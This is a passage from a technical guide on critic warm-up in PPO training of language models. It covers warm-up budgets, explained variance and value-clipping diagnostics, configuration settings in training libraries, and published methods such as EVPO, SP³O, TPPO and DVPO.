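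*VAPO* used 50 warm-up steps, the *EasyPPO* runs of Zhou and colleagues used 30, and *EVPO* by Pan and colleagues used 200. These counts are hard to compare because the number of responses per step varies so much. Two warm-ups with similar step counts can differ by a factor of 27 in total responses.

| Warm-up | Critic-only training | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| *VAPO* | 50 steps of 8,192 responses | 409,600 |
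| *EasyPPO* | 30 steps of 512 responses | 15,360 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 1,800 to 2,400 steps on stored responses | 32,000 |

Learning rates and starting weights differ too, and none of these projects shows how its warm-up would have performed with another project's budget. Setting a maximum number of responses and stopping when the metrics level off is better than copying another project's step count.

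Sampling the responses can take more compute than training the critic on them. *Knowing When to Ask* estimates that its warm-up for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 420 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, with about 300 for sampling responses that used tools and about 110 for training the critic. The PPO run that followed took about 400 GPU-hours, so the warm-up roughly doubled the total. Most of the warm-up doesn't have to be repeated, though, because the policy is frozen and the developer can reuse stored responses for other random seeds, learning rates or critic checkpoints.

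### Explained variance and learning rates in T1

*T1*, the September 2026 report on a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent, gives the clearest published example of a critic without warm-up. The cold-started critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for about half the run. In the production run, which began with a trained critic, explained variance stayed positive throughout.

*T1* obtained that critic from an unusual warm-up that trained both the policy and the critic for one pass over about 14,600 tasks, then kept only the critic. The production run loaded the critic's weights, without the optimizer's stored averages, and needed only two recalibration rollouts. The method is wasteful if the discarded policy has no other use, but it's a sensible way to salvage something from a disappointing run.

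The production run seems to have started with a critic trained in an earlier run. *T1* describes an earlier run with a cold-started critic on the same tasks, which improved the base model only from 43.8 to 47.2 percent on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, and calls the trained critic that run's lasting contribution. If so, the two curves show the same critic early and late in its training, not two parallel experiments. The comparison then demonstrates that a critic can get through its bad phase before the production run begins, but not how that run would have gone without a pretrained critic.

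The two runs also differed in their tasks, starting policy and reward. The earlier run gave 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, while the production run gave the number of checks the agent's work passed, divided by 20. Tasks had from a few to about 35 checks each. If the critic can guess from the instructions how many checks a task has, it can predict much of the variation in this reward before the agent acts. Part of the rise in explained variance could therefore come from a reward that is easier to predict.

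*T1* trained the critic at a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the policy at 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 15. Its introduction mentions a factor of 30, apparently because it compares the critic's rate with a base rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 increased explained variance from −39 to +0.11, and a ratio of 30 shortened the warm-up further. With a higher critic learning rate, explained variance also first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50.

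The policy's reward stayed flat in all these runs, so they are evidence that a high critic learning rate shortens the warm-up, but not that it improves the policy. Yuan and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶, only twice the policy's, which may be one reason their critic still benefited from a second 50 steps.

Value clipping can also slow the warm-up. *T1* clips value predictions, as many PPO implementations do, and uses a range of 0.2. The loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the same prediction held within 0.2 of its old value. Once a prediction has moved 0.2 toward its target on one batch, the second error is larger and its gradient is zero, so the loss on that prediction stops moving it closer.

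This limit makes sense when the critic is nearly right, but a cold-started critic needs much larger corrections. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of returns is at most 0.25, so an explained variance of −33.6 means errors with a standard deviation of up to 2.9. At about 0.2 per batch, correcting an error of that size takes around 15 batches, however high the learning rate. Clipping may therefore be part of the reason *T1*'s explained variance stayed negative for so long. Since no policy update depends on the critic during a true warm-up, the developer can turn clipping off until policy updates begin.

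### Which responses to train on

By default, the warm-up uses the same prompts as the PPO run. *Knowing When to Ask*, the tool-use paper from May 2026, tested whether choosing the prompts more deliberately helps. Its policy answers questions using a search engine and Python, and its critic predicts the probability of a correct answer before and after each tool call. The table compares three starting points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

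| Warm-up data | Calibration error | Separation of questions (AUC) | HotpotQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 0.043 | 0.93 | 47.9 |
| Random | 0.137 | 0.72 | 43.8 |
| No warm-up | 0.238 | 0.54 | 39.2 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate, across groups of questions with similar predictions. The AUC is the chance that the critic ranks a question the model can answer unaided above one it can't, so random guessing scores 0.5. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer.

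Without warm-up, the policy lost about 9 points. The random-data and no-warm-up results each come from a single run, but the paper also reports the same comparison for a 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds. Averaged over five benchmarks, the scores were 48.0 with curated data, 43.6 with random data and 39.8 without warm-up. At that model size, the effect is much larger than the variation between seeds.

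The method depends on its critic more than ordinary PPO does, because it computes the credit for each tool call at $\lambda = 0$. The paper's ordinary PPO baseline, at $\lambda = 0.95$, gained less from the same curated warm-up, improving on HotpotQA by 5.3 points at the larger size and 1.7 at the smaller.

The model first answered 16,000 questions five times each without tools. A question counted as within its knowledge if at least one of the five answers was right. The model also answered every question once when instructed to use a tool. The final training set of 32,000 responses had equal numbers with and without tools and covered a wide range of topics. Critic training continued for at least 1,800 steps and until the critic passed three checks on held-out data: an AUC of at least 0.70, an explained variance of at least 0.45, and a change in its value estimate in the right direction after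 at least 60 percent of searches.

Most details of this recipe made little difference. With the smaller model, the paper tested stricter definitions of the model's knowledge, other mixtures of easy and hard questions, and one search engine instead of two. None of these changes lowered scores by more than about 1.3 points on average, while random data lowered them by 4.4. All the variants kept the pairs of responses with and without tools, so random data may have done worse because it lacked this contrast, though no experiment removed the contrast alone.

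Warming up the critic with two search engines scored 0.4 points higher than using only the one that PPO used, even though the single-engine warm-up matched the later run exactly. The difference is small, but it suggests that a critic can benefit from seeing both helpful and unhelpful search results, even in proportions that the policy won't encounter.

Choosing some prompts more often than others is safe in principle, because the value of each prefix stays the same. Choosing responses by their outcome teaches the critic wrong values. If the policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time and rewards are ±1, the correct value is −0.8, but a critic trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions learns a value of 0. Changing how the policy responds, for instance by telling it to use a tool, also changes the values, so such responses are safe to train on only if the critic can see the instruction.

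Unrepresentative warm-up prompts can bias the critic even when every response is genuine. Suppose the policy solves 90 percent of the warm-up problems but only 10 percent of the problems PPO then trains on. If the critic can't distinguish the two sets, it predicts 0.8 for the harder problems, where the correct value is −0.8. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an immediate answer then gets an average advantage of −1.6, while another token of reasoning gets about 0. PPO therefore discourages the policy from finishing, which is the reverse of the length collapse in the ByteDance runs.

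The prompts used to pretrain the critic don't have to be the same as those used to train the policy. The critic in *T1* learned on one collection of terminal tasks and kept a positive explained variance on another. When the two sets differ, running a few critic-only steps on the new prompts is a precaution that takes little compute.

### Warm-up in a shared network

When the critic and policy share a network, a cold start causes two problems. Bad predictions lead to bad advantages, as they do with a separate critic. The gradients of the value loss also change the policy through the shared layers, most strongly while the predictions are worst. *Knowing When to Ask*, which uses a shared network, argues that these early gradients corrupt the shared layers with changes that the policy then has to unlearn. Its runs without warm-up have both problems, so the 9-point drop doesn't show how much each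 contributes.

Training the critic during warm-up still changes the layers it shares with the policy. *Knowing When to Ask* limits these changes by using a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the shared layers, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the value head. As a rough estimate, 2,000 steps at the lower rate can move a weight by at most about 0.001. The PPO run makes 40,000 updates at 10⁻⁶, which allows about 40 times as much movement. The warm-up changes are therefore small by comparison, but no policy loss or KL penalty constrains the policy during warm-up.

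A developer can measure the effect by comparing the policy's token probabilities and task accuracy before and after the warm-up. If the policy has drifted too far, the obvious remedy is to freeze the shared layers and train only the head. That leaves little to train if the head is a single linear layer, which has about 3,600 parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. The two-layer head in *Knowing When to Ask* has 12.85 million, which makes training the head alone more promising, although the paper doesn't test it.

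### Settings in NeMo RL, verl and OpenRLHF

Training libraries usually control the warm-up with one setting, the step at which policy training begins. In NVIDIA's NeMo RL, it is `policy_training_start_step`. According to NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the library still samples and scores responses during the warm-up and skips only the policy's updates. The default is 0, which means no warm-up. The guide's example uses 10 steps, or 5,120 responses at the batch size in its sample configuration. That is a third as many responses as in *EasyPPO*'s warm-up and one-eightieth as many as in *VAPO*'s.

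Changing this number alone doesn't reproduce the procedure above. The sample configuration sets $\lambda$ to 0.95 and leaves the critic's separate $\lambda$ empty, so the critic's targets also use 0.95. It also clips value predictions at 0.2. A warm-up like the one in *VAPO* needs at least these changes:

```
ppo:
  policy_training_start_step: 50
  adv_estimator:
    gae_lambda_value: 1.0      # the critic's targets are the final rewards
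value_loss_fn:
  cliprange: null              # no value clipping
```

The number of passes over each batch, `critic_ppo_epochs`, defaults to the policy's setting of 4. With more passes, the critic can learn more from responses that took a lot of compute to generate, but it is more likely to overfit. NeMo RL can also load a critic from an earlier run through `warm_start_value_checkpoint`. It loads only the weights and resets the optimizer, as *T1* did.

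Asynchronous sampling makes the warm-up faster. Some GPUs generate responses while others train, so a response may come from a slightly older policy than the one being updated. NVIDIA recommends using responses at most one policy update old, because older ones bias the advantages. During the warm-up the policy doesn't change, so responses don't go out of date, and the generating GPUs can work far ahead of the critic. The setting `warmup_generation_lead_steps` controls how far.

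An asynchronous system must stop generating responses from the frozen policy before they would be too old to train on. Suppose policy training starts at step 10 and responses can be at most one update old. The frozen policy can generate the batches for steps 10 and 11, but a batch for step 12 would be two updates old. NeMo RL therefore generates from the frozen policy only up to the start step plus the age limit, here step 11. Without such a rule, an asynchronous system could finish warming up the critic and then train the policy on a long queue of outdated responses.

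The open-source library verl has a comparable setting called `trainer.critic_warmup`, and OpenRLHF has used `--freezing_actor_steps`. Both have been off by default. Names and behavior change between releases. For example, an earlier version of the NVIDIA guide has the start step but neither the asynchronous options nor the critic checkpoint. In any library, users with a separate critic can test the warm-up by comparing the policy's weights before and after it, which should be identical.

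Critic warm-up is also easy to confuse with learning-rate warm-up in a configuration file. NeMo RL's sample settings for the critic include `lr_warmup_iters: 10`, which gradually raises the critic's learning rate over its first 10 iterations. This setting does not delay policy updates, so a developer who sets only this value still starts training the policy without critic warm-up.

A learning-rate ramp can also make the critic-only phase less effective. If the critic's learning rate rises linearly from near zero over 10 steps and the policy starts training at step 10, the critic's learning rate averages only about half its intended value before then. The critic-only phase should be several times longer than the ramp. If the policy's learning rate also ramps up, that ramp should begin when the policy starts training. Otherwise, the ramp could finish while the policy is frozen, and the policy's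 first update would use the full learning rate.

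## Checking whether the critic is ready

A developer can test a warmed-up critic before the policy first changes. Most of the tests need one batch of fresh responses from the frozen policy, preferably to prompts held out of the warm-up. The developer records the critic's prediction at every token and each response's final reward. The batch should cover many prompts. If it has 512 responses, each to a different prompt, and half are right, the mean return has a standard error of about 0.04 under rewards of ±1. The error can be several times larger if the batch instead has 32 responses to each of 16 prompts, because the mean then depends largely on which prompts the developer drew.

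### Value loss and explained variance

The value loss is the first thing to check because every training log contains it. It should be compared with the loss from the best constant prediction, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of problems the policy solves. If the policy solves 40 percent, that loss is 0.48. A held-out loss that has leveled off at 0.30 is then a good result. At 0.60, a constant would do better, and at 12, the predictions are probably on the wrong scale. Some code omits the factor ½ from the loss or logs the clipped version, so the developer should check the formula before comparing.

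The next thing to check is explained variance, which should be positive and have leveled off, not be "sufficiently low" as Yuan and colleagues put it. No single target suits every task, because the highest achievable value differs between tasks.

The two numbers also check each other. If $L$ is the value loss and $c$ is the average prediction minus the average return, then

$$2L = (1 - EV)\,\mathrm{Var}(R) + c^2$$

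With 40 percent success, $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is 0.96. A loss of 0.30, which is half the mean squared error, implies an explained variance of about 0.38 if the predictions have no constant offset $c$. If the log shows an explained variance of 0.60 instead, the residual variance is 0.40 × 0.96, or about 0.38. Subtracting that from the mean squared error of 0.60 gives $c^2$ = 0.22, so the predictions are too high or too low by almost half a point on average. This calculation requires the loss and the explained variance to come from the same tokens with the same weighting.

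A critic can have negative explained variance and still have learned something. Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The errors then have a variance of 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, so explained variance is −2. Multiplying the predictions by 0.25 would raise explained variance to 0.25, the square of the correlation. So I'd log the correlation too. If it is clearly positive while explained variance is negative, the predictions have the wrong scale but their ranking is partly right.

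### Why a negative value adds noise, and what EVPO does about it

Pan and colleagues derive the meaning of the sign for $\lambda = 1$. Write the return as $R = V^\pi(s) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the luck that remains after prefix $s$, and the critic's prediction as $V^\pi(s) + \delta$, where $\delta$ is its error. The variances of $V^\pi(s)$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are the $S$, $E$ and $N$ of the earlier formula. The advantage is the return minus a baseline:

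$$\text{critic:}\quad \mathrm{Var}(R - V) = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon - \delta) = N + E$$

$$\text{batch mean:}\quad \mathrm{Var}(R - \bar R) = N + S$$

The second line treats the batch mean $\bar R$ as a fixed number. Dividing the first variance by the second gives $(N+E)/(N+S) = 1 - EV$. At an explained variance of −0.4, the advantages therefore have 40 percent more variance than they would with the batch mean as the baseline, and at +0.4 they have 40 percent less. The derivation assumes that the critic's error is unrelated to the sampling noise. This assumption fails on responses the critic has already trained on, where it may have memorized the noise, and explained variance is then too high.

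Pan and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as a problem for a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining two noisy estimates. The best blend is $(1-K)V + K\bar R$ with

$$K = \frac{E}{E+S}$$

Nobody can compute $K$ from a batch, because the true values are unknown. But $K$ is below ½ exactly when explained variance is positive. EVPO (explained variance policy optimization) therefore uses the critic when explained variance is above zero and the mean return otherwise. The critic keeps training either way. Switching entirely between the two loses some accuracy near the boundary, since at $E = S$ an equal blend would halve the baseline's error variance.

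The table gives the best validation success rates in percent. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and the math problems come from a competition-level collection.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Math | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

Each score comes from 32 tasks with 16 attempts each. The Sokoban gain is large, while the math gain of about 4 points could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues also varied the switching threshold from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best. Higher thresholds led to a late collapse, and lower ones slowed early training.

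EVPO's guarantee covers the variance of the advantages, not the policy's score. It also holds for the true explained variance, but the method decides when to switch using an estimate from a few responses, and Pan and colleagues give no bound on that estimate's error. The guarantee doesn't extend to $\lambda < 1$, where a critic can reduce variance and still bias the updates.

Explained variance also depends on which responses it is computed over. EVPO's pseudocode computes it separately for each prompt and falls back on that prompt's mean, which is a harder baseline to beat than a single mean for a mixed batch. Before the first token, all responses to a prompt share the same prefix and therefore the same prediction, so explained variance there is exactly 0. The method therefore needs predictions from later in the response, but the pseudocode doesn't specify which ones.

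Before building the switch, Pan and colleagues tried two simpler ways to handle the early phase when the critic is still poor, testing them on Sokoban and FrozenLake. In the first, they trained the critic alone for 200 steps. In the second, which they call "cold-start" (nearly the opposite of what the term means here), the policy started training immediately, but its advantages used the batch mean for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake while the critic trained in the background. Both converged faster and had steadier curves than ordinary PPO with the same seed.

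The two remedies differ a lot in how many extra responses they need. On Sokoban, the 200 warm-up steps of 128 responses each add 25,600 responses, or 40 percent of the number in the 500-step main run. On FrozenLake, the main PPO run lasted only 200 steps, so the warm-up was as long as the training. Delaying the critic needs no extra responses, so it is attractive when sampling takes a lot of compute. However, the delay is fixed in advance and can be too short. In the ordinary Sokoban run, the critic's bad phase lasted three times as long as the delay. It would be better to let the critic take over once explained variance has been positive for several batches.

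### Offset, token position and calibration

A constant offset in the critic's predictions doesn't change explained variance, so the third check compares the mean prediction with the mean return. A difference within two standard errors is fine. At $\lambda = 1$, advantage normalization removes the offset. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the offset cancels out of every temporal-difference error except the last. A critic whose predictions are 0.4 too high then lowers the advantages of roughly the last 20 tokens, which penalizes finishing the response.

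The mean return must include responses that hit the length limit. Zhou and colleagues show that a critic trained only on completed responses learns the average return of completed responses. Suppose 30 percent of responses hit the limit and score −1, and the rest average +0.4. The true mean is −0.02, but a critic that predicts 0.4 will match the logged mean exactly if the logging code also drops the truncated responses.

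Errors can cancel in the overall mean, so the fourth check repeats the comparison by token position. At position 500, for example, the developer averages the predictions for all responses that are still running and compares the result with the average final reward of the same responses. The two averages should match at every position, apart from sampling noise, but they can change from one position to the next. If long responses fail more often, for example, both averages should fall at later positions.

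Absolute token positions are better for this test than percentages of the response. The prefix shows whether a response has reached token 500, but the halfway point depends on the response's final length, which can help predict success and isn't available to the critic at that point.

The average advantage at each position, computed with the run's $\lambda$, should be near zero. Initializing the critic from a reward model inflates the advantages at early positions. If they are still inflated after the warm-up, the first thing to check is whether the critic's target still uses $\lambda = 0.95$.

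The fifth check is calibration. The developer takes one prefix per response, since additional prefixes from the same response share its outcome and add little. The developer then sorts the prefixes into perhaps ten groups by predicted value and compares each group's average prediction with its average return. Responses in a group with predictions around −0.6 should succeed about 20 percent of the time. If the groups predicted at −0.9 and +0.9 have average returns of −0.4 and +0.4, the predictions are too extreme.

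A critic that outputs the mean return everywhere is perfectly calibrated, so the calibration test should be paired with a measure of separation, such as the AUC that *Knowing When to Ask* reports next to its calibration error.

### Fresh rollouts from the same prefix

All the checks so far compare the critic's predictions with one outcome per response. The most direct test is to stop a response partway, have the policy finish it many times from that point, and compare the average reward with the critic's prediction there. This is easy with a language model because a program only has to feed the partial text back in.

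In *VinePPO*, an early study of this kind, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared the critic's predictions with success rates estimated from 256 continuations per prefix. They trained 1.1- and 7-billion-parameter models on math problems, after an extensive search for good PPO settings. The critic's accuracy rose to only about 65 percent, counting a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the estimated success rate. Averages of a few sampled continuations, which their method uses in place of a critic, reached 70 to 90 percent. The critic ranked alternative next steps from the same point barely better than chance.

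The 0.05 margin is strict. An average over 256 samples has a standard error of 0.03 when a prefix's true success rate is one half, so even a perfect critic would fall outside the margin about 11 percent of the time. The ranking result is more worrying. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, so a critic can be nearly right at most prefixes by repeating its estimate for the prompt, and still miss the few steps that decide the outcome.

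### Critics that stay flat within a response

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this failure value flattening. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on math problems at $\lambda = 1$. For 64 responses from the smaller model's runs, they sampled 128 to 256 continuations at each of 19 intermediate points. The values estimated from these continuations often jumped between neighboring points, while the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Training included a critic-only warm-up of 20 batches of 512 responses, so flattening can also occur in critics that were warmed up.

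A critic can have high explained variance without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Suppose the return is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and half the prompts are easy, with a 90 percent success rate, while half are hard, with a 10 percent rate. A critic that predicts 0.8 for every prefix on the easy prompts and −0.8 for every prefix on the hard ones has an error variance of 0.36, against a return variance of 1, so its explained variance is 0.64.

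Li and colleagues' measurements show this split developing. As PPO training went on, the critic's average prediction for a response got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Meanwhile, the share of the variation in predictions that lay within responses shrank. For the comparison with sampled values, they divide the squared error over a response's prefixes into two parts:

$$\overline{(V - V^\pi)^2} = \big(\bar V - \bar V^\pi\big)^2 + \overline{\big[(V - \bar V) - (V^\pi - \bar V^\pi)\big]^2}$$

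Bars denote averages over the prefixes of one response. The first part is the error in the response's average value, and the second is the error in how the value varies across prefixes. For a critic that predicts the same value for every prefix, the second part equals the variance of the true values within the response.

The harm from a flat critic depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, it is still a valid baseline and only adds some variance. At $\lambda = 0.95$, its temporal-difference errors are close to zero until the last token, so only the last few dozen tokens get a noticeable advantage, and the reasoning before them gets almost none.

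Li and colleagues propose two causes. One follows from giving every token the same target $R$. The loss over a response of $T$ tokens then splits into

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(V_t - R)^2 = (\bar V - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(V_t - \bar V)^2$$

and the last term penalizes any variation within the response. The other cause is redundancy: neighboring prefixes share nearly all their text, so their gradients point in similar directions and pull the predictions together.

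The penalty is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the full loss still has its minimum at the true value of every prefix. A critic with enough data and capacity would learn the jumps, so the penalty can matter only because training is finite.

The remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss at only three points in each response, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, and adds a fourth at 95 percent in responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token. At the first three points, the critic's error in predicting the ups and downs in value fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent. Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

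| Main points for the value loss, 4-billion model | Math accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token (ordinary PPO) | 37.60 |
| Three random points | 36.59 |
| 20, 50 and 80 percent | 44.65 |
| 30, 60 and 90 percent | 45.57 |

The result for random points fits the theory poorly. Three random points also shrink the penalty and usually lie far apart in a response of several thousand tokens, yet they did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues read this as support for even spacing, but it could equally mean that covering the late part of the response matters most. Leaving out the point at 95 percent lowered accuracy only to 44.10 but raised the rate of repetitive output from 1.12 to 18.33 percent.

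SP³O is worth trying on a flat critic, mainly because it takes a small change to the loss mask. I wouldn't make it the default, because the gain at 8 billion parameters is modest and nobody has published a test of sparse supervision during the warm-up alone.

*TPPO*, from an overlapping team, has the result closest to a warm-up, because it trained critics against a fixed policy. It measured how often the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value between two points. An ordinary critic was right 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many true changes are too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but restricting the test to changes larger than the noise only raised the figure to 51.2 percent. In one response, the chance of success fell by 0.99 when the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had a single solution, but the critic's prediction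 rose by 0.04.

*TPPO* changes the critic's output rather than its loss mask. For a reward of 0 or 1, the value is a probability of success, and Bayes' rule makes its log-odds change by a simple amount with each token $y_t$:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \mathrm{logit}\,V^\pi(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

The critic outputs one such increment per token, and the running total gives the value. This raised the directional accuracy to 52.7 percent, or 53.9 percent for the larger changes, so the improved critic is still wrong about nearly half of the changes. The policies gained 7.0 and 8.4 points on math over ordinary PPO. A two-point rise in directional accuracy seems small next to that, so either a slightly better critic improves the policy a lot or the gain has another source.

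### A cheaper test for flatness

Li and colleagues' full comparison takes between 156,000 and 311,000 continuations, far too many for a routine check. A smaller version is enough to catch a flat critic. The developer picks 20 responses to problems that the policy solves about half the time. In each response, the developer chooses one prefix that ends before a visible mistake or breakthrough and one that ends after it, then samples 32 continuations from each prefix, for a total of 1,280. The difference between two success rates then has a standard error of at most 0.125, so a drop of 0.5 is easy to detect.

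If the batch has several stored responses per prompt, the developer can run a screening that takes even less compute. At a fixed token position, the developer subtracts each prompt's average return from its returns and its average prediction from its predictions, then computes explained variance on what remains. This removes the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts. The result should be positive and generally grow toward the end of the response. If it stays near zero while ordinary explained variance is high, the critic has mostly learned which prompts are hard.

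### When to start the policy

At $\lambda = 1$, a positive explained variance on held-out prompts and a small offset are enough to begin, because the critic's remaining errors add variance but no bias. At a lower $\lambda$, the checks by token position and from fresh rollouts matter just as much, and failing them is a reason to raise $\lambda$ or keep training the critic.

Explained variance can be high later in the run even when training is failing, because a failing policy's returns can be very predictable. Zhou and colleagues trained one baseline, HL-Gauss PPO, with a critic that predicts a distribution over possible returns. On a coding task, the critic's explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, and on a search task it stayed positive while scores fell.

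| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Value loss above the constant-prediction line, explained variance positive | Constant offset | Compare mean prediction with mean return, then correct the head's bias |
| Explained variance negative, correlation with returns clearly positive | Predictions on the wrong scale | Fit returns to predictions and rescale the head |
| Explained variance negative, correlation near zero | Too little warm-up, a head that failed to load, or a wrong tokenizer or template | See whether the critic can fit one small batch, then inspect its inputs and weights |
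| Good results on warm-up prompts, poor ones on held-out prompts | Memorized prompts | Test earlier checkpoints on the held-out prompts |
| Overall mean right, but errors change with token position | Remains of a reward-model start, or critic targets with λ below 1 | Check the critic's λ, train longer and plot again |
| Explained variance high across prompts, near zero within them | Value flattening | Sample continuations before and after visible mistakes |
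| Predictions fit stored responses but not fresh continuations | Different policy, temperature, length limit or selection by outcome | Repeat the checks on new responses with the run's exact settings |
| Explained variance swings widely between batches | Few prompts per batch, or nearly identical returns | Use more prompts and log the variance of the returns |

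## Pretraining one critic for use across runs

Warming up a critic can take as much compute as the PPO run that follows, as it did in *Knowing When to Ask*. A developer who plans several runs would prefer to warm up the critic once, save it and load it for each run. If the saved critic needs no further updates, later runs also avoid the memory and time needed to train it.

A critic is hard to reuse across runs because a value function is specific to one policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts the critic with the reward model, which stays fixed to give the policy a stable objective. The critic has to estimate the current policy's return, so its estimates become outdated if it stops learning as the policy changes.

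### What a stale critic does to the advantages

If the old policy reached the right answer from a given prefix 20 percent of the time and the new policy reaches it 60 percent of the time, then with rewards of ±1, the prefix's value has risen from −0.6 to +0.2. A critic trained on the old policy and then frozen still predicts −0.6. At $\lambda = 1$, a success therefore gets an advantage of +1.6 instead of the correct +0.8, and a failure gets −0.4 instead of −1.2. The average advantage over the new policy's responses from this prefix is +0.8, when it should be 0.

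At $\lambda = 1$, this error adds noise but no bias, as any critic error does. It raises the mean squared advantage from 0.96 to 1.6. Subtracting the batch mean removes only part of the error, because a policy rarely improves equally on every problem.

At a lower $\lambda$, a stale critic can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose the policy continues from this prefix with a direct calculation half the time and with a substitution the other half. The old policy succeeded 30 percent of the time with the calculation and 10 percent with the substitution. The new policy has learned to carry out the substitution and succeeds with it 90 percent of the time.

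| Next step | Old success rate | New success rate | Correct advantage | Frozen critic, λ = 1 | Frozen critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 30% | 30% | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Substitution | 10% | 90% | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the substitution still leads by 1.2, as it should. At $\lambda = 0$, PPO discourages the method that the policy has just learned. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the result depends on how soon the text shows that the substitution is working. The critic's rising predictions can correct the sign if this takes a few dozen tokens, but they come too late if it takes hundreds.

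A stale critic's low predictions can also encourage early answers, as those of a critic copied from a reward model do.

### A value model trained on stored preferences

*Lean and Mean* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) proposes training a value model once and keeping it fixed during policy training. Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) replaces both the reward model and the trainable critic with one global value model, $Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, y_t)$, which estimates the return after the policy adds token $y_t$ to prefix $s_t$. The input $\tau$ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, and is meant to identify the policy whose value the model should estimate.

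The training data are stored responses with scores. The scores can come from an existing reward model, or the developer can assign +1 to the preferred response in each pair and −1 to the other. The value model starts from the SFT model and minimizes

$$\big(r_t + \gamma\, Q_\phi(\tau, s_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) - Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, y_t)\big)^2$$

This loss pulls each prediction toward the prediction one token later, except the last, which it pulls toward the score. The two kinds of scores worked about equally well. On held-out pairs, the value model picked the better response 64 percent of the time when trained on reward-model scores and 67 percent when trained on preferences.

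The developer then freezes the value model and trains the policy with PPO's clipped objective. The advantage is the model's output after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. No observed reward enters this formula, so PPO reinforces any token whose value the model overestimates, regardless of the reward the response receives. Errors in the frozen model therefore matter more than errors in an ordinary baseline.

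Huang and colleagues compared DVPO with ordinary PPO on two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to open-ended questions.

| Starting policy | Arena-Hard, PPO | Arena-Hard, DVPO | AlpacaEval 2, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.4 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
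| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 42.6 |

DVPO did at least as well as PPO throughout, but the largest gaps may partly reflect weak PPO runs. With Mistral, GRPO scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as DVPO and far above PPO. Huang and colleagues also list no critic warm-up in their PPO settings.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, DVPO reduced memory per GPU by 23 percent, from 79.0 to 60.5 GB, and time per step by 32 percent, from 70 to 48 seconds. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 34 and 43 percent. The memory advantage comes mostly from not training a critic, so it nearly disappears against GRPO, which also trains no critic and needed 64.4 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. DVPO was still 17 percent faster per step than GRPO, which generated five responses per prompt.

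### Does a separate reward model add information?

Huang and colleagues justify their design with a theorem. They argue that a pretrained reward model and a pretrained value model provide equivalent guidance if the developer collects no new human judgments during policy training. In that case, training a reward model and then a critic would add nothing over training a value model directly.

The proof converts each model into the other. A reward model yields values through the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a token by the values of the tokens that follow:

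$$Q(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta}\big[Q(s_{t+1}, y_{t+1})\big]$$

Rearranging the equation recovers the rewards from the values. The difference between the two models' policy gradients then shrinks to zero as the models' errors do.

The theorem assumes that no new ground-truth rewards arrive, that the policy stays within the range of text that the stored data cover, and that the value model is accurate for the policy being trained. The accuracy assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because the expectation in the equation is over next tokens sampled from the current policy, $\pi_\theta$, and so changes with each policy update. The proof recomputes this expectation for the reward model but assumes that the frozen value model's estimate of it is already correct.

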